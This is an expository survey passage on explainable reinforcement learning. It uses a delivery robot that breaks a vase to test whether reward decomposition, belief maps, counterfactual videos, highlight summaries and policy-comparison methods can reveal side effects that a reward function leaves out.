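Shortening the list can hide a side effect from an auditor. If the short route also scuffed a wall, at a penalty of 0.5, movement's advantage of 2 would still exceed the total disadvantage of 1.5, and $v$ would still be 0. The vase's penalty alone would exceed $v$, so the explanation would leave out the wall. The shorter list is enough for someone who only wants to know why the robot went that way, but a person looking for side effects should read the whole list.

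MacGlashan and colleagues also judge a part by its influence, which is how much the robot's decision would change if that part were removed. They designed this measure for continuous choices, such as how hard to fire an engine, but it also applies to a choice between routes. Without the vase part, the delivery robot would still take the short route, so the penalty has no influence on that choice. If a penalty for damage takes points from the robot on every trip but never changes its route, the penalty is almost certainly too small, unless the damage is acceptable.

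Juozapaitis and colleagues found something similar in Lunar Lander, a standard exercise in which a program lands a simulated spacecraft. The reward function gives +100 for a safe landing and −100 for a crash, and smaller "shaping" rewards for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad, which help the program to learn. Just above the pad, the minimal explanation consisted of speed and distance from the pad, although one would expect the crash penalty to dominate there. The true goals hardly affected the decisions, but the program still landed safely, so nobody watching it would have noticed. In a later version of the exercise, MacGlashan and colleagues also found that several shaping rewards kept a large influence throughout training.

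### A warehouse robot and a robot arm

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (Iucci, 2021) applies reward decomposition to a simulated warehouse robot that shares its floor with people. A navigation program plans the robot's path, and a learned program scales its speed near obstacles. An earlier version of the learned program slowed or stopped the robot too often, whatever the situation.

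Iucci changed several things at once:

- **Actions.** The old program chose one of four speed factors for each wheel separately. The new one chooses a single factor for both wheels from twelve, between 0 (stop) and 1.4.
- **Safety zones.** The old zones around the robot shrank when it slowed down, so obstacles seldom counted as close and the robot got little practice with danger. The new zones have a fixed size, and the learned program acts only when an obstacle is inside one.
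- **Reward.** Iucci rewrote the reward function as five types: distance from the nearest obstacle, a speed that suits the risk, progress towards the goal, turning direction, and collision.

Plotting the five reward types separately let Iucci check that none accidentally outweighed the others. Four ranged from about −150 to 200, while the collision reward was deliberately set at −5,000 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The new robot used the whole range of speeds, but so many things changed at once that it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the decomposition.

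The charts also showed some odd choices. In one scene, the robot was moving fast and turning towards an obstacle, and it multiplied its speed by 0.9 although a factor of 0.4 would have scored better. Overall, the trained robot picked the best-scoring factor 44 per cent of the time, up from 16 per cent early in training.

Those figures need to be read with caution, because the charts appear to show only the reward for the next moment, although Iucci defines the explanations in terms of Q-values, as Juozapaitis and colleagues do. A robot that picks the action with the highest Q-value would always match a chart of its own Q-values, so it may have made some of the "wrong" choices for the sake of later rewards. The difference between immediate reward and Q-value matters even more for safety. In another scene, a person stood close to the robot, and Iucci compared stopping with driving on at 0.7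 of the speed. The collision part showed a difference of 0, presumably because neither action would cause a collision in the next instant. An accurate Q-value would have included the chance of hitting someone a few moments later.

Iucci found other weaknesses with a second method, which summarises a robot's usual behaviour in sentences. When the trained robot was slow and had plenty of room, it tended to keep its speed instead of accelerating, and Iucci suggests a penalty for this. A barely trained robot would speed up when it was already moving fast and an obstacle was dangerously close. After full training, its most common response in that situation was to stop, but Iucci counted 680 of 4,668 cases in which it still sped up. These weaknesses all concern speed and obstacles, which the reward function already covered.

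The tiny movements a robot arm chooses among are harder to name than speed factors, because a twitch to the left could be the start of reaching for any object on that side. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, therefore explain whole actions, such as "pick up whatever is at this point". For each part of the reward, a neural network turns the camera image into a map with one Q-value per pixel. The robot adds the maps together and acts at the pixel with the highest total.

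They tested this on a simulated arm with a suction cup, which earned 1 for picking up a cube rather than a bowl and up to 1 more for the object's colour, depending on its place in the rainbow. In one example, the robot preferred a blue cube to a red one:

| Part | Blue cube | Red cube | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.557 | 0.017 | +0.540 |
| Shape | 0.516 | 0.745 | −0.229 |
| **Total** | **1.073** | **0.762** | **+0.311** |

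Colour decided the robot's choice. The gap in the shape row is harder to explain, because both objects are cubes and would earn the same reward for shape. It must come from the network's estimates, perhaps of how likely each grasp was to succeed or of what the robot would pick up later. A user who read the row literally would wrongly conclude that the red cube was more cube-shaped than the other.

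The arm performed no worse with its reward split, making the best available choice 91 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for an ordinary learner. Lu and colleagues also trained a simulated flying robot to choose landing places that were flat and not grey, and they used ChatGPT to answer questions about the numbers in plain language. They suggest that parts for sound or weight could be added. None of the existing parts would have registered a bowl that the arm swept off the table while reaching for a cube.

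### Choosing the parts

Critics can fairly object that the designer chooses the parts, but this often takes little extra work because many robots already have reward functions with several terms. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training robots in the real world, learns a separate Q-value for each term simply because that makes learning easier. MacGlashan and colleagues only had to expose terms that were already in the code of their eight tasks. When the code does not separate the terms, *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model rewrite it to return a separate, named number for each objective. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) needs no labels and searches for parts of the reward that can each be pursued without collecting the others.

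The objection is much stronger when it is about what these techniques can't show. Each one divides up an existing reward, so if neither the +10 nor the −4 accounts for the vase, the vase won't appear in any of the parts.

Even a harm that the reward function counts can be hidden if one part combines it with something else. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a robot arm with a single "transport" reward that covers both progress towards the goal and avoiding collisions. If the delivery robot's designers had put movement and the vase into one part called "trip", that part's difference would be 2 − 1 = +1. Every number in the explanation would be correct, but it would show only an advantage and not the breakage.

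*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) partly solves this problem. It learns which aspects of the state drive each part of the reward and the chosen action, so the vase might show up as a cause of the "trip" reward. Splitting the "trip" part beforehand is simpler. More parts give the robot more to learn and people more to read, but Iucci still recommends using more than five. For finding side effects, it seems sensible to give every kind of damage its own part, however small the penalty.

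### When the Q-values are wrong

The difference between two Q-values is only as accurate as the less accurate of the two, and a robot usually has much less experience with the action it rejects than with the one it prefers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations depend heavily on how well the robot has learned, and MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the values are the program's estimates and may be wrong.

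Decomposition makes some errors easier to spot. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed large positive values for the speed penalty in one of their Lunar Lander programs, although the penalty could only be negative. They traced the fault to the software that adjusts the neural network, which had produced small errors early on that later updates amplified. The error would have been very hard to see in the total. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly saw the predicted value of the crash penalty drift above zero, and forced it to stay negative.

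MacGlashan and colleagues also compared what the program predicted for each part with what it then received. Near the end of each landing, the predictions for the landing reward went flat when they should have kept rising. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the reward, and nothing the program could observe changed during the wait, so it couldn't tell how close the reward was. After they gave the program a measure of the time since the spacecraft stopped moving, the predictions improved markedly.

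Neither check would catch a value that is wrong because the robot lacks experience. If the delivery robot has never gone near the vase, a value of 0 for the vase part has an allowed sign and matches the robot's record.

In a task larger than the delivery example, correcting a penalty can change what the robot does at many later points. The old parts of the expected reward describe only the old policy, so the engineer has to retrain the robot and examine the new parts. The parts also have to be examined again whenever an adaptive robot's policy changes.

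Making the penalty very large as a precaution can also backfire. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) notes that a robot with too much weight on its efficiency penalties may stop exploring and never learn its task. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a simulated two-legged walker stand still because its penalty for falling dominated early training. When they instead raised the weight of that penalty gradually from 0.01 to 1, the walker made much better progress.

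### Which side effects the method can expose

Reward decomposition can reveal that an effect has been given the wrong weight. The vase with a penalty of 1 has its own row, and a small loss beside a larger gain is what an engineer would see if the penalty were too low. The method needs a separate part for the damage, reasonably accurate Q-values, and a reader who knows how large the penalty should be. It seems to suit human readers, since *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* found it useful in two user studies for identifying what a program prioritises. Because Q-values concern the future, an engineer can compare the loss with the gain before the robot has broken anything in the real office.

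Splitting the expected reward can't reveal a side effect that the reward function leaves out, because each part comes from a term in that function. The delivery robot's original table would look the same if the corridor were empty. Someone who knows the office might notice that the vase is missing from the list of parts, but they would have to think of it themselves.

An unrepresented effect stays hidden for the same reason, and here the designers can't simply add a vase part, because the robot has no information about the vase. The flat predictions in Lunar Lander come closest to an exception. They revealed something missing from the program's description of the world, but only because the reward function already included a reward for landing. In the office, a person could deduct a point by hand whenever a vase broke. If the vase moved from day to day, a robot that couldn't detect it would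 keep mispredicting the deductions, and an engineer could infer that the state lacked something. But someone would already have to notice the broken vases to make those deductions.

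## Whether an explanation can show what the reward leaves out

However finely an engineer splits the delivery robot's expected reward, no part for the vase appears unless the designers gave it a term in the reward function. This suggests a general argument against looking for omitted effects in explanations:

1. An omitted effect has no influence on the reward.
2. An explanation built from the reward reports only what influences the reward.
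3. Therefore, an explanation built from the reward cannot name an omitted effect.

The reasoning is valid, and its conclusion is true for reward decomposition. But explanations built from something else, such as the states the robot expects to pass through or the behaviour people expected from it, might still show what the reward leaves out.

### How far the premises hold

An effect that the reward function leaves out can't influence the reward, but one that it weights wrongly does, so the argument doesn't apply to mis-weighted effects.

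An effect that the reward function omits may still change later rewards. The function gives the same number for a whole vase and a broken one. But suppose the robot needs one extra move to get round the broken pieces. The short route then returns 10 − 5 = 5, which is one point lower because of the broken vase but still better than 4. A decomposed explanation would attribute the lost point to movement. Someone who knew that the corridor takes four moves might ask about the fifth, but the explanation would still have no entry for the vase. The premise should therefore be that an omitted effect has no reward of its own, and the conclusion still follows.

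The premise about explanations has a bigger gap. A Q-value is a sum over everything the robot expects to do, with each step multiplied by its reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{x,b} H_{s,a}(x,b)\,R(x,b)$$

Here $H_{s,a}(x,b)$ is the expected number of times the robot takes action $b$ in state $x$ if it starts with action $a$ in state $s$. (With discounting, later steps count for less.) If the robot's state records the vase, then states with a broken vase have their own entries in $H$, even when $R$ ignores the vase. The sum that gives $Q$ hides these entries, so an explanation based on $H$ can include the vase, but one based on $Q$ can't.

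### The outcomes a robot expects

A conventionally trained robot stores only $Q$, and Yau and colleagues proved that nobody can in general recover the expected outcomes from it. Their proof uses an example in which two actions lead from the starting state to two different states, and neither action earns a reward. In each of those states, one final action earns 2 and the other earns 1. Both opening actions therefore have a Q-value of 2, and two different policies are equally good. The starting state has a value of 2 under either policy, so we can't work out from that value which states the robot expects to visit.

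The proof applies to Q-values on their own. Someone who also knows where each action leads can trace the robot's route by following the highest Q-values, as long as there are no ties. The route shows what the robot will do, which may differ from what it learned to expect during training. The route is probably more useful than those expectations for finding a broken vase, but tracing it requires a model of the office or a trial run.

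Yau and colleagues instead collect $H$ while the robot learns. Whenever the robot updates a Q-value, it makes a matching update to a second table:

$$H_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,H_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,H_{\text{old}}(s_{\text{next}},a^+)\bigr)$$

This is the Q-learning rule with the reward replaced by $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$, a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. As before, $a^+$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. $H$ is called a belief map. If $H$ and the Q-table both start at zero, multiplying the map by the rewards gives exactly the robot's Q-values. This holds at the start because both are zero, and it continues to hold because every update mixes old and new values in the same proportions in both tables.

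Suppose the delivery robot's state records its position and whether the vase is intact, and the vase breaks during the second move. A summary of its map would look like this:

| Expected number of moves | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with the vase intact | 2 | 6 |
| Starting with the vase broken | 2 | 0 |

The vase appears in this map although nobody assigned it a penalty or suspected a problem. A person still has to notice it, and a map for a real office would have far more entries.

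Yau and colleagues tested the method on blackjack, on balancing a pole on a moving cart, and on a simulated taxi that fetches a passenger. One blackjack program had learned from a small, fixed set of past games and stopped taking cards too early. Its map showed that the program overestimated its chance of going bust, which a simulation of its future games would not have revealed. In the taxi task, comparing the maps for the best and second-best moves revealed two different routes with the same estimated value. When neural networks replace tables, the maps no longer match the Q-values exactly, and the taxi's contrastive maps were noticeably fuzzier. The method is best suited to small problems that people can easily picture. Yau and colleagues did not look for side effects in any of the experiments, so the case for using belief maps to find them rests on the mathematics.

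Predictions about a few events may be easier to read than a map of every state. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* describes a method that learns the probability that any user-defined event will happen a given number of steps after an action. The paper tests the method on a taxi with limited fuel, which earns 20 points for dropping off its passenger and loses 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel. Among other events, the explanation shows how likely the taxi is to get stuck in traffic, which the reward function doesn't distinguish from any other move because both cost 1 point.

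An engineer could likewise define the event "the vase breaks" for the delivery robot. The predicted probability would be 1 at the second move of the short route and 0 throughout the long one. Unlike a belief map, this requires somebody to think of the vase first, and it also requires accurate predictions for routes the robot seldom takes. The taxi's average errors were tiny, but for actions it would not normally choose, the largest errors in a predicted probability ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the event. Most errors were underestimates, because the learned values started at zero. Underestimates are the dangerous errors in a safety check because they make an unfamiliar route look less harmful than it is.

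### Consequences that played no part in the choice

The predicted consequence of an action may not be a reason the robot chose it. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) argue that predictions can soundly explain a robot's preference only if the robot uses them to form it. They built programs that do this, in which one neural network predicts future totals for features that people have chosen, such as fuel use, and another combines the totals into a Q-value.

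To explain a preference, they list the difference in each total between the two actions, along with a weight. They call the explanation sound if the differences multiplied by their weights add up to the difference in Q-values. For the delivery robot, a sound explanation could look like this:

| Feature | Short route minus long route | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 0 | 10 | 0 |
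| Moves | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| Broken vases | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **+2** |

The vase row shows that the short route breaks one more vase and that this made no difference to the robot's choice. An effect missing from the reward should appear in the table this way, so an engineer can use the table to find such effects while still seeing the robot's true reasons.

Lin and colleagues typically show only the contributions, though, as a bar chart. The vase's bar would have no height, and their method for shortening long explanations would drop it, so someone checking for side effects needs to see the differences as well. The choice of features also matters. The features in their tests came from the variables that describe the state and from those used to calculate the reward, and only the state variables could include something that the reward omits.

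The weights can also mislead, because the program learns them. At the junction, weights of 4 for a delivery, 0 for a move and 2 for a broken vase would also give Q-values of 6 and 4, but would wrongly suggest that the robot gains from breaking vases. Experience from other positions would normally rule these weights out, but features that always occur together are hard to separate.

### What would have happened on the other route

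Another way round the argument is to compare the robot's behaviour with what a person expected. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) let a user ask why a robot did one thing instead of another. Their example is a small grid in which a program must reach a goal while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. To answer a question, the method

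1. adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user named, which produces an alternative policy. The bonus fades with distance, so that the program gradually returns to its own policy;
2. simulates both policies with a model of how actions change the world;
3. translates the results into everyday terms, such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster";
4. lists the consequences that only one of the policies has.

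If the receptionist asked why the delivery robot hadn't taken the long route, the answer could be that the short route saves two moves and breaks a vase. But the answer could include the vase only if someone had already put "vase broken" on the list of terms. Van der Waa and colleagues mention the option of listing the results the developer had in mind while writing the reward function. That is a poor way to find side effects, because a developer who had thought of the vase would probably have included it in the reward.

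The method can also follow only the most likely course of events. If the vase broke on one trip in ten, it would stay whole on the most likely trip, and the explanation would leave out the breakage. A prediction of the probability that the vase breaks would instead show 0.1.

Van der Waa and colleagues asked 82 people to compare example explanations for the grid. Participants tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. This was a small pilot study of preferences, and the grid was so simple that the reason for a single move was often obvious.

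A video can explain behaviour without a list of terms. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) showed viewers what a simulated car did, together with what happened when it was made to take its second-best action and then follow its own policy for several more steps. A similar video of the office would show the vase falling over as long as the simulator included the vase, even if the reward function and the robot's state both left it out. Viewers could also recognise damage that nobody had thought to list.

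Nobody can watch every moment, so the program selects those with the greatest difference in value between the two outcomes:

$$\bigl|V(s_{\text{actual}}) - V(s_{\text{alternative}})\bigr|$$

where $V$ is the return the robot expects from a state. This brings the reward function back in. Suppose the corridor were wide enough for the robot to pass the vase on either side in the same number of moves, and it broke the vase only when it passed on the left. Both outcomes would have the same value, so this moment would score 0 and viewers would be unlikely to see it. Damage that the robot could avoid at no cost is the least excusable kind, and this way of selecting moments gives it the lowest priority.

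Another problem with forcing only one action is that the robot may turn back afterwards. After one move along the long route, the delivery robot is five moves from the front desk whether it continues or turns back and takes the short route, so it may break the vase in both videos. When Amitai and colleagues selected moments by comparing the Q-values of different actions, their cars returned to their original course so quickly that the videos looked almost identical. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead, which is closer to van der Waa and colleagues' approach.

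The video method works only when the program chooses from separate actions, according to *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but many robots choose from a continuous range of speeds or forces. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* reports that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of learned behaviour only in simplified settings, such as grid worlds and Atari games.

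Amitai and colleagues tested their videos in two user studies. They trained three cars with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping right. Participants saw four moments for each car and judged which of two rewards mattered more to it. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| What participants saw | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
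| Summary videos only | 0.31 | not tested |
| Videos with the alternative outcome | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward decomposition | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Alternative outcome and reward decomposition | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination clearly did best. Amitai and colleagues describe each method on its own as better than random, which is hard to reconcile with these scores if every question had only two possible answers. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, some because they found it confusing.

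Every question was about something the car was rewarded for, so the studies can't show whether viewers would notice an effect the reward function leaves out. But they suggest that outcomes and reward parts give people different information. In the office example, the reward parts would explain why the robot chose the short route, and the video would show what happened to the vase.

Any comparison leaves out what the alternatives have in common. If the robot scraped the lift door before reaching the junction on every trip, a list of differences between the routes would not include the scrape. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) reports a user study in which people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones. Complete explanations were never worse, at least when they were reasonably short. Someone searching for side effects has a further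 reason to start with a complete explanation, because it can include effects that every route shares.

### A high chance of success

Some explanations do describe outcomes and are easy to understand, but still miss the vase. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, propose telling users how likely an action is to lead to success, because a Q-value such as −0.181 means nothing to most people. They give three ways to estimate this probability:

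- **From memory.** The robot records its moves and calculates how often each one was part of a successful attempt.
- **By learning.** The robot keeps a second table, which it updates much like its Q-values but with a signal for success in place of the reward.
- **By introspection.** The robot converts its Q-value directly, using the formula below, where $R^T$ is the total reward for finishing the task. It limits the result to between 0 and 1.

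$$\hat{P} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T} + 1$$

Both of the delivery robot's routes always reach the front desk, so the first two methods would eventually give 100 per cent for each, which doesn't explain the robot's choice. The formula, with 10 as the total reward, gives 89 per cent for the short route and 80 per cent for the long one. The short route gets the higher figure because it saves two moves, but it is no more reliable than the long one.

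Now suppose a cleaning trolley blocks the long route on one day in ten. The robot could then truthfully report a 100 per cent chance of reaching the front desk by the short route and a 90 per cent chance by the long one. Most people would probably find this a convincing reason to take the short route, but it gives them no hint that the robot will break the vase on the way.

People like such explanations. For *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) recruited 228 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed 183 responses, after excluding people who finished in under five minutes. Participants saw a robot before and after an action in four settings: a grid-shaped island, a simulated set of rooms, a simulated arm sorting coloured objects, and a real humanoid robot on video. They read an explanation based on either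 a Q-value or a probability of success, and rated its usefulness from 0 to 10. For one move, the explanation gave either a Q-value of 0.621 or an 89.7 per cent probability of reaching a table.

| Participants | Q-value explanation | Probability explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 84 people with little or no knowledge of machine learning | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| 22 people who considered themselves experts | 7.33 | 8.36 |

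The non-experts also rated explanations that compared two actions slightly higher than probabilities of a single action (7.88 against 7.25), while the experts rated the comparisons lower (8.15 against 8.58).

The gap among non-experts is large, and they plainly learn very little from a bare Q-value. But the participants never had to use an explanation to predict a robot's behaviour or find a fault, and Cruz and colleagues say they have not yet measured trust. A rating of 7.56 therefore shows that people found the explanation useful, but not that it included everything they needed to know.

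The learning method can avoid this problem because its success signal is separate from the reward. Somebody could count a delivery as successful only if the vase survived. The robot would then report a 0 per cent chance of success for the short route and 100 per cent for the long one, but would still take the short route, since the signal doesn't affect its choices. That contradiction would be easy to notice. However, someone has to include the vase in the definition of success, and a person who defines success as reaching the goal is likely to make the same omission as the reward function.

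### Expectations that nobody wrote down

Designers often leave things out of a reward function because they are wrong about what the robot will do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) uses this idea to define misspecification. It assumes that a person has expectations about which states the robot will visit and how often, such as never visiting a state with a broken vase. The person writes a reward function that, in their understanding of the task, leads to behaviour that meets all these expectations. The reward function is misspecified if at least one optimal policy for the real robot violates an expectation.

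Suppose the delivery robot's designer believes the robot can squeeze past the vase. In the designer's model of the office, the short route has a return of 6 and leaves the vase intact, so a penalty for breaking it seems unnecessary. But the robot is wider than the designer thinks, so with the same reward function it breaks the vase. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people may leave out an outcome, such as a robot jumping onto a table, because they wrongly think it is impossible.

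Rewriting the reward function can't always solve the problem. In one example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the robot's supervisor believes the reverse. Any reward function that looks right to the supervisor will therefore lead the robot to the unsafe state. Explaining what each switch does could help by correcting the supervisor's mistake.

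One method for finding unstated expectations combines the reward function with a model of what the person believes. If none of the best policies in the person's model visits a state, the person may want the robot to avoid it. If all of them visit a state, the person may want the robot to go there. The robot looks for a plan that satisfies all these possible wishes and asks questions if it can't find one.

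In the office, the designer expects the robot to use the short corridor and leave the vase whole. The states the robot may need to avoid therefore include those with a broken vase and the whole long route. It can't reach the front desk without entering one or the other, so it has to ask. The designer would say that the robot must not break the vase, may use the long route and needn't use the short one. The robot then takes the long route. The reward function contained no information about the vase, but combined with the designer's beliefs, it was enough for the robot to ask the right question.

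Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this in five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares. The robot needed an average of about 1 to 14 questions, depending on the grid, and under four minutes of computing. A simplified form of inverse reward design, which can't ask questions, violated an average of about 1 to 6 expectations. These results are encouraging, but a computer answered every question correctly, and the robot had a complete model of what the person believed. Real designers may give inconsistent answers, and their beliefs are much harder to obtain.

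People also leave out what they consider inevitable. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum and expects to walk past certain landmarks on the way. The tourist doesn't know about the metro, so doesn't think to ask for a route above ground. The paper's method finds states that the user thinks every route must pass through, and the user is then asked whether they want to visit those that the chosen route would miss. The method requires only a set of possibilities for what the user believes. It assumes that people can recognise a state they want when asked about it, even if they couldn't have listed all such states beforehand. That assumption seems reasonable, and it is also why a question about the vase may work when an instruction to "list everything that matters" has failed.

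### Effects outside the robot's description

The robot can ask these questions only if it can represent what they are about. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the person and the robot use the same set of states, or at least that each state in the person's model corresponds to one or more of the robot's. Suppose the robot has only ten states, one for each position, while the designer also distinguishes an intact vase from a broken one. The designer then has 20 states, and the robot's ten can't cover them because each can correspond to only one of the designer's. The robot can't ask whether to avoid a broken vase, because it has no state in which the vase is broken.

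A belief map has the same limitation. It would show four moves along the corridor and nothing about the vase. Translating the robot's states into everyday terms wouldn't help either, because the state after the second move is identical whether or not the vase has broken.

The missing information has to come from observing the world. If a camera on the ceiling recorded every broken vase, an engineer could train a predictor on the recordings, and it could learn that turning into the short corridor usually leads to a breakage. The robot's description of the world would not have to change. But the engineer would need the camera and a reason to look for broken vases in its recordings.

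Video of the robot's behaviour can reveal such an effect even if nobody has named it in advance. A simulated video may not show it, because an engineer who left the vase out of the robot's state may also have left it out of the simulator. Watching the robot make trips through the real office avoids this problem, especially if the receptionist is among the viewers. But the robot may then break something before anyone learns of the danger, so the first trips should use cheap objects of the same size in place of the valuable ones.

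## Finding side effects in a robot that keeps learning

Watching the delivery robot's first trips shows what its policy does then. An adaptive robot keeps changing its policy, so an explanation that was correct when engineers approved the robot may be wrong a month later.

### The same reward function, a different route

Suppose the designers subtract 3 for a broken vase. The returns are then

- short route: 10 − 4 − 3 = 3
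- long route: 10 − 6 = 4

and the robot takes the long route. An engineer who compared the parts of the two Q-values would see that the vase penalty outweighs the two saved moves, and would probably approve the robot.

Then somebody rearranges the furniture, and the long route grows from 6 moves to 8. Its return falls to 10 − 8 = 2, while the short route still returns 3. The robot switches to the short route and breaks the vase on every trip, although the reward function has not changed.

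The robot can make this switch without exploring, because it already learned a Q-value of 3 for the short route in practice before it went into service. A few slow trips lower the long route's Q-value from 4 towards 2. Once that value drops below 3, the robot switches to the short route, and people may not notice until it has broken the vase.

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change a learning robot can meet. In virtual drift, the robot's observations change but the best action in given circumstances doesn't, as when somebody repaints the corridor. In real drift, the same observation calls for a different action than before. The furniture causes real drift because the view from the junction is the same as last month, but the robot should now turn the other way.

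If the long route takes $L$ moves and the vase penalty is $v$, the robot spares the vase when

$$10 - L > 10 - 4 - v, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad v > L - 4$$

To protect the vase, the penalty had to exceed 2 before the furniture moved, and it has to exceed 4 afterwards. In the old layout, penalties of 3 and 300 would have produced the same behaviour, so no test there could have shown whether 3 was too low. If the vase is worth only 3 moves to its owner, the penalty is not too low and the robot is right to switch.

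An engineer could have predicted this, because the two returns differed by only 1 and a single extra move on the long route would have produced a tie. That is easy to work out for one junction and one vase, but in a real building there are too many possible changes. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) calls this problem design-time uncertainty, meaning that developers can't anticipate every situation a system will meet or the precise effect of each action. Engineers therefore need explanations while the robot is in service, and a way to decide which moments to examine.

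### Clips of important moments

One way to save attention is to show people a short video of the moments that matter most. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, call a state important if a wrong action there would cost the program a lot of future reward:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

For a self-driving car, the choice at a motorway exit is important because missing the exit means a long detour, while the choice between two equally fast streets isn't.

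To make a summary, their program runs simulations and calculates the importance of each state as it comes up. It keeps a fixed number of clips and replaces the least important one whenever it finds a more important one. For the arcade game Pac-Man, it ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 states each, including 10 states after the important moment so that viewers could see what followed. A second version compares each new moment with the most similar clip already in the summary, so that the summary doesn't fill up with near-identical escapes from ghosts. In two studies, with 40 and 48 people, viewers were better at picking the stronger of two Pac-Man programs when they watched these summaries than when they watched randomly chosen clips.

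Would such a summary include the vase? Take the original reward function, with no vase penalty, and suppose that the robot can either drive on or turn back at each position in the corridor. Turning back wastes two moves, so every position in the corridor has an importance of 2. The junction also scores 6 − 4 = 2. The moment before the robot hits the vase is therefore exactly as important as any other moment on the trip, and only luck would put it in the summary. (This trip is so short that one clip would cover all of it, but a day's work in a large building wouldn't fit.)

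With a vase penalty of 100, however, the long route returns 4 and the short one −94, so the junction scores 98 and the summary would certainly show it. Viewers would see the robot turning away from the vase. The measure works well for damage that the reward function already penalises heavily, which is also the damage the robot is least likely to do.

With the penalty of 3 and the rearranged furniture, the junction scores only 3 − 2 = 1, while every position in the corridor still scores 2. The decision that breaks the vase is therefore the least important of the trip by this measure. Adaptive robots have this problem more generally, because a low score means the best and worst actions have nearly the same value, and a small change in the surroundings can reverse such a choice. An engineer who wants to know what the robot may do differently next month should look at near-ties as well as the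 highlights, although most near-ties will be harmless.

Amir and Amir note that the measure depends on the program's own Q-values, so it may miss situations people consider important if the program is poorly trained. They suggest combining the importance scores of several programs. This would help with poor training, but not with an omitted effect if all the programs learned from the same reward function. Researchers could usefully test whether Q-values for other goals, such as the random auxiliary rewards that Turner and colleagues used to penalise side effects, pick out better moments.

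Another option is to choose moments by something other than value. Sequeira and Gervasio's *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) goes beyond differences in Q-values, and one of its criteria, according to Feit and colleagues, is how rarely a situation occurs. A broken vase is rare at first, so this criterion could flag it even if the reward function has no penalty for breaking it, as long as the robot's state records the vase. Somebody has to look soon, though, because a broken vase is no longer rare after a few weeks of daily breakages.

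### Comparing the new policy with the old one

An engineer who has already approved one version of the robot can concentrate on what has changed since. Comparing separate highlight summaries of the old and new versions is a poor way to find these changes. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) explains that two good programs may rate the same moments as important and act identically in them, so their summaries look alike even if the programs behave differently in many other places.

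Their own method searches directly for disagreements. It works like this:

1. One program, the leader, acts in a simulator. At every state, the method also works out which action the other program would take.
2. When the two actions differ, the second program takes over for a limited number of steps, and the method records where it ends up.
3. The simulator returns to the point of disagreement, and the leader carries on.
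4. The programs swap roles, because each leads to different parts of the world.

Amitai and Amir use this method to compare two different programs, but an engineer could also compare the robot's current policy with a saved copy of the approved one. In the office, the saved copy takes the long route at the junction and the current policy takes the short one. The method would find this disagreement from the actions alone, even if the reward function didn't mention the vase. The engineer could also find disagreements without a simulator, by running the saved policy on the robot's computer and recording the actions it would have taken.

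In a large building, the two programs may disagree thousands of times. Amitai and Amir rank disagreements by the difference in value between the last states that the two programs reach. They value each state by putting both programs' valuations on a common scale and adding them. The ranking is meant to filter out cases such as overtaking on the left or the right, where the programs soon reach the same position. But it again depends on reward, so, like the value-based selection of moments for videos, it gives low priority to damage that doesn't reduce the robot's reward.

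*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes a related experiment on showing people how a grid-world program changed after each of five updates. One group saw the old and new versions side by side on the board where they had just given feedback, another on a board drawn at random from 18, and a third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A control group was only told that the program had changed. The random board has an advantage for finding side effects, because choosing the board with the largest difference in score would again miss changes that don't affect the score.

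A single number can also show that a policy has changed. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), a paper on removing one user's corrections from a robot that learns online, gives two policies the same 1,000 states and averages the distance between their actions. Because training is partly random, the paper also retrains the reference policy with three new seeds and measures the distance of each new version from the original. Only distances above this noise floor suggest a real difference.

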